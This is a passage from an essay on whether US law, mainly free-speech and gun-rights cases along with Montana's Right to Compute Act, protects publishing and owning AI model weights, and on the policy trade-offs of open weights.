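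The post doesn't call for a ban. It argues that a takeover by advanced AI is a greater danger, which open weights reduce by helping outside researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. It says this awareness might also make it harder to use AI in a coup. The post still calls publishing weights at that level of capability "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and declines to campaign for it. It recommends that developers remove virology from the training data, which might cut the risk by half or more, and that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders much more carefully. Zuckerberg also favours controls on physical materials, which would protect people whichever models were open.

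The citizens whom advocates most want to protect could do much of what they need with a model that fits on a laptop, while the greatest dangers for now come from larger models. A commenter on the post pointed out that small models reach dangerous levels later, and that developers can more easily leave virology out of them because few customers would mind. That suggests publishing small models freely and being much more careful with the largest. But small models keep catching up with older large ones, so a capability that needs a rack of servers this year may soon be available on a dissident's or a terrorist's laptop.

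## What courts make of the comparisons

The two comparisons could decide cases in American courts. The First Amendment's protection of free speech may cover published weights if they are like a cipher's source code, and the Second Amendment may cover them if they are like rifles. If either amendment applied, a government that restricted weights would have to justify the restriction to a judge. The encryption comparison is more likely to succeed, although the ruling most often cited for it has no legal force.

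### Bernstein and the Snuffle cipher

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It relied on a hash function, which reduces a text to a short fingerprint. The export rules didn't restrict hash functions, because nobody can recover a message from its fingerprint, but Snuffle turned one into a cipher. It hashed a secret key together with some of the text it had already encrypted, then combined the result with the next piece of the message. A recipient with the same key could compute the same hash and use it to recover that piece.

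Bernstein wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and can read. He needed a licence under the export rules, and the State Department refused to license either the paper or the code. He sued and won in a federal district court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one.

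Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the majority thought cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do, but the judges answered that programmers also write source code for other people to study. They also objected to the licence system because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and didn't let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

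The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules and let Bernstein post his work, so the court never issued a new opinion. No judge has to follow the 1999 reasoning, though many have cited it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, sums up the result as "code is speech" and now uses the case to oppose export controls on language models.

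*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a more reliable precedent because the opinion still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test. A law passes if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules passed.

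The following year the Second Circuit applied the same test to a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the code could be speech but still upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A court that accepted model weights as speech could uphold a ban on distributing them for the same reason.

### Numbers that nobody reads

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks even the reasoning in *Bernstein* doesn't cover weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert can't tell what the model's weights mean without running the model or analysing it with more software. People share weights mainly so that computers can use them.

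He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger*. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If everything that teaches people about itself counted as speech, the First Amendment would cover bank robbery, because a robbery shows people how to rob a bank.

Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. If someone published weights to protest regulation, a court would apply something like intermediate scrutiny. People may also have a right to use language models, just as they have a right to play video games even if a game's compiled code isn't speech. In April 2024, he doubted that this right would help open weights much, since most people used closed models such as ChatGPT. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable has since shown that a closed model can become unavailable overnight, which gives users a better argument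 that they need their own copies.

### Models of speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees. His *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) distinguishes a model's weights from the program that runs it. The program is a set of instructions, and courts already let governments restrict some instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs. The weights are data that, in a language model, represent an enormous collection of human writing. Developers choose what goes into that collection, as an editor does with an anthology.

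In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and tailor the law narrowly to it. He adds that national security laws have sometimes survived this test.

Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the raw data on a CD either. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD player turns the data into one song, while a model produces millions of different answers, many of them in sentences that no person wrote or chose. Paradis acknowledges the difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive.

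His example of China is more persuasive. Officials there audit training data and answers to make sure that models express approved ideas. If Congress banned a model's weights because the model criticised the president, an American court would surely call the ban censorship, whether or not weights count as speech. The government's reason for a restriction may therefore matter more than how weights are classified. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein use the same distinction to defend safety laws. They argue that a limit on sharing weights that have dangerous capabilities targets what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such limits, even on source code.

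Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes an early ruling in which a judge doubted that "words strung together by an LLM" qualified. TechFreedom warns that this view would let the government dictate what models say. If the group is right, officials would struggle to defend a ban on weights based on the model's opinions, but could more easily defend one based on its ability to break into computers.

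Most of the best open models are Chinese, which complicates any speech claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, probably couldn't bring such a claim, though its American users might. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 the court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because of the data it collected on Americans. A model that someone downloads and runs at home sends no data to China, so the government would need a different reason to restrict it.

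### Licences with safeguards

Courts may not settle these questions for years. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. Two weeks earlier, Conner (2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the White House's unpublished framework already amounts to licensing, though it leaves out open models.

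An older case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), suggests what such protections might look like. Maryland required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that it must go to court and prove its case to keep a film off the screen, and that the judge must rule promptly. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* had no comparable protections. A licensing scheme for weights that followed *Freedman* might give an agency 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish unless the agency persuaded a judge to block publication.

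Vagle's approach would add little burden if weights are not speech, and it could keep the whole scheme from being struck down if they are. Its weakness is that the film rules treat delay as the main danger. Wrongly allowing a film usually does little harm, but if a judge wrongly allows the release of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, nobody can recall it. Thirty days may not be enough to find out whether a model has that ability.

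Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, think in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that weights are probably unprotected and that courts would probably uphold a licensing system even if they were protected. They see administrative law as a larger obstacle, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on a question of great economic or political importance. Thorlin, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026), likewise thinks recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

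A dispute over open weights may reach the courts through export law. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's view that the June order against Anthropic had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", and identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. But the order concerned a model on a company's own servers. If officials used the same statute to stop someone from publishing weights, the courts would face much the same question that the Ninth Circuit left unresolved.

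### Heller and the meaning of "arms"

*District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the five-to-four majority, said the founders valued a militia partly because men who are trained in arms and organised are "better able to resist tyranny". He also thought the fear that the federal government would disarm the people explained why the founders put the right in writing. But he held that the right doesn't depend on serving in a militia and is mainly about self-defence.

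Scalia read "arms" to include weapons that did not exist in the eighteenth century, so AI wouldn't be excluded merely for being new. But he meant weapons that a person can carry. He relied on old dictionaries that defined arms as weapons of offence or armour of defence, including anything a man wears for his defence or takes in his hands to strike someone.

Scalia also limited the right to weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and accepted a tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual weapons". He acknowledged the objection that if the government can ban military rifles such as the M-16, a citizen militia can't serve the purpose the amendment describes. He conceded that an effective modern militia might need weapons that few people own, and that small arms might be useless against bombers and tanks, but he held that this did not change what the right means.

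*Heller* protects handguns kept at home for self-defense but lets the government ban the weapons that would be most useful against an army. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the Second Amendment will protect AI as a counterweight to the state.

It would be hard even to show that weights count as arms. A laptop running a language model is easy to carry, but people don't use the model to strike anyone, and most use it for work unrelated to fighting. An advocate could argue that a model that finds and repairs software flaws is a kind of armour, and that the government itself once classed encryption as a munition. The second argument is weak because officials wrote the munitions list to control foreign trade, and the list also covers warships and missiles.

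If a court accepted the armour argument, the common-use rule would favour small models that millions of people run and give the least protection to the most capable ones. Open Source Defense prefers the Second Amendment because the amendment's supporters admit that a technology is dangerous, but that admission could help the government under *Heller*.

Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent that the rule is circular. Legislators would have to ban a very dangerous new weapon before it became popular, because after that they would lose the power to do so. Applied to model weights, the rule would give developers a reason to distribute them as widely as possible before anyone objected.

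Lower courts have mostly been arguing about which weapons are in common use. The full Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, struck down New Jersey's ban on assault weapons and large magazines in July 2026, according to Law360's *Full 3rd. Circ. Wipes Out New Jersey Assault Weapons Ban*. In September the same court upheld the federal ban on machine guns, as Law360's *Machine Guns, Silencers Aren't Protected By 2nd Amendment* reports. On 2 December the Supreme Court heard *Khaya v. Cook County*, a challenge to bans on the AR-15 rifle. A decision is expected in June, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (2026). A ruling for the gun owners would probably protect more rifles, but it wouldn't classify model weights as weapons.

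### Defense Distributed's gun files

A file for printing a gun raises the questions about code, speech and weapons together. Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes designs for 3D-printed guns. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department made the company take its files down under the arms-export rules it had once applied to Snuffle. By then, people had downloaded the Liberator about 100,000 times. The company sued, and the government settled in 2018.

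New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action that July if Defense Distributed kept offering the files to people in the state. The company took them offline and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company put the files back online in 2020, with a screening system that turns away most people in New Jersey.

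A three-judge Third Circuit panel ruled unanimously against Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Writing for the panel, Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but rejected "code is speech" as a general rule. She thought *Junger*'s comparison with music failed because some code has only purely functional uses, and a musical score has none. She found navigation charts a closer comparison. They convey information, but courts treat them as tools because people rely on them instead of considering them as arguments.

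Under her test, a court looks at:

- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- whether its purpose is to do something, to express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed lost because it hadn't given the court enough facts to apply the test. Its complaint listed types of file and asserted that all of them had scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't explain what the files contained or which ones the law prohibited. The company declined the trial judge's offer to let it add these details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether working gun files are speech, although Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, tells gun owners that the court ruled out protection for "pure code". Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*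 (2026) presents the ruling as good news for technology companies because the judges at least agreed that code can qualify as speech.

The company also claimed a Second Amendment right to make guns. The judges dismissed this claim without deciding whether such a right exists, because nobody in the case alleged that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

The test's result would probably differ between releases of weights. When a company publishes a model for customers to run, most of the communication is between a person and a machine. A researcher who releases a small model with a paper, so that others can check her findings about how it stores facts, has a much better claim. This distinction would be hard to apply on a site like Hugging Face, which can't easily tell why each person wants a file.

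Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code simply because it communicates something, or only when there is further evidence of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not decided whether to take the case. If they do, their answer could matter more for open weights than anything courts have said about AI so far.

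### Montana's right to compute

A state legislature can avoid these questions by creating a new right, as Montana did in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. Under the act, state and local governments may restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that Paradis wants. The act defines computational resources to include software, cryptography and machine learning, so a model on a Montanan's laptop would almost certainly qualify, whether or not it counts as speech or a weapon.

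The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with the nuisance that a data centre causes its neighbours. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing a biological attack also qualifies, and it would probably win. The act does not change intellectual property law. It requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to have a plan for managing the risks.

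Judges have had few chances to interpret the act, and its influence so far seems mostly political. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has published a model version. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a similar right to the state's constitution, where it would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law like Montana's.

These laws would do little against the measures Washington discussed in 2026. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana couldn't protect a resident from a federal ban on Chinese models. The act restrains governments, not companies, so it wouldn't have helped a customer in Billings whom Anthropic cut off in June. It protects owning and using computers and software, but it is less clear that it protects publishing weights for other people.

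### What the law protects and what restrains a tyrant

Courts have often protected something other than what a person resisting a tyrant would need. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code and expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. But most people who want to hide their messages need a ready-to-run program. If courts follow Rozenshtein, they will protect the research paper and the training code but not the weights, which are the only part a dissident can use.

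A tool can also restrain the powerful without any legal protection. PGP worked in countries with no meaningful free-speech law, and Myanmar's rebels printed guns without seeking a court's approval.

A legal right is most useful before a tyrant takes over, while officials still obey judges. Bernstein's victories added to the pressure on the Clinton administration because it expected to have to comply. A tyrant who ignores the courts can also ignore a ruling about weights. Before then, however, a right to publish and keep models would let people collect copies, buy hardware and learn to use it without fear of prosecution.

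That right would still not guarantee them any weights to download. Both amendments limit the American government, so they neither require a company to release its next model nor protect a Chinese developer from its own government.
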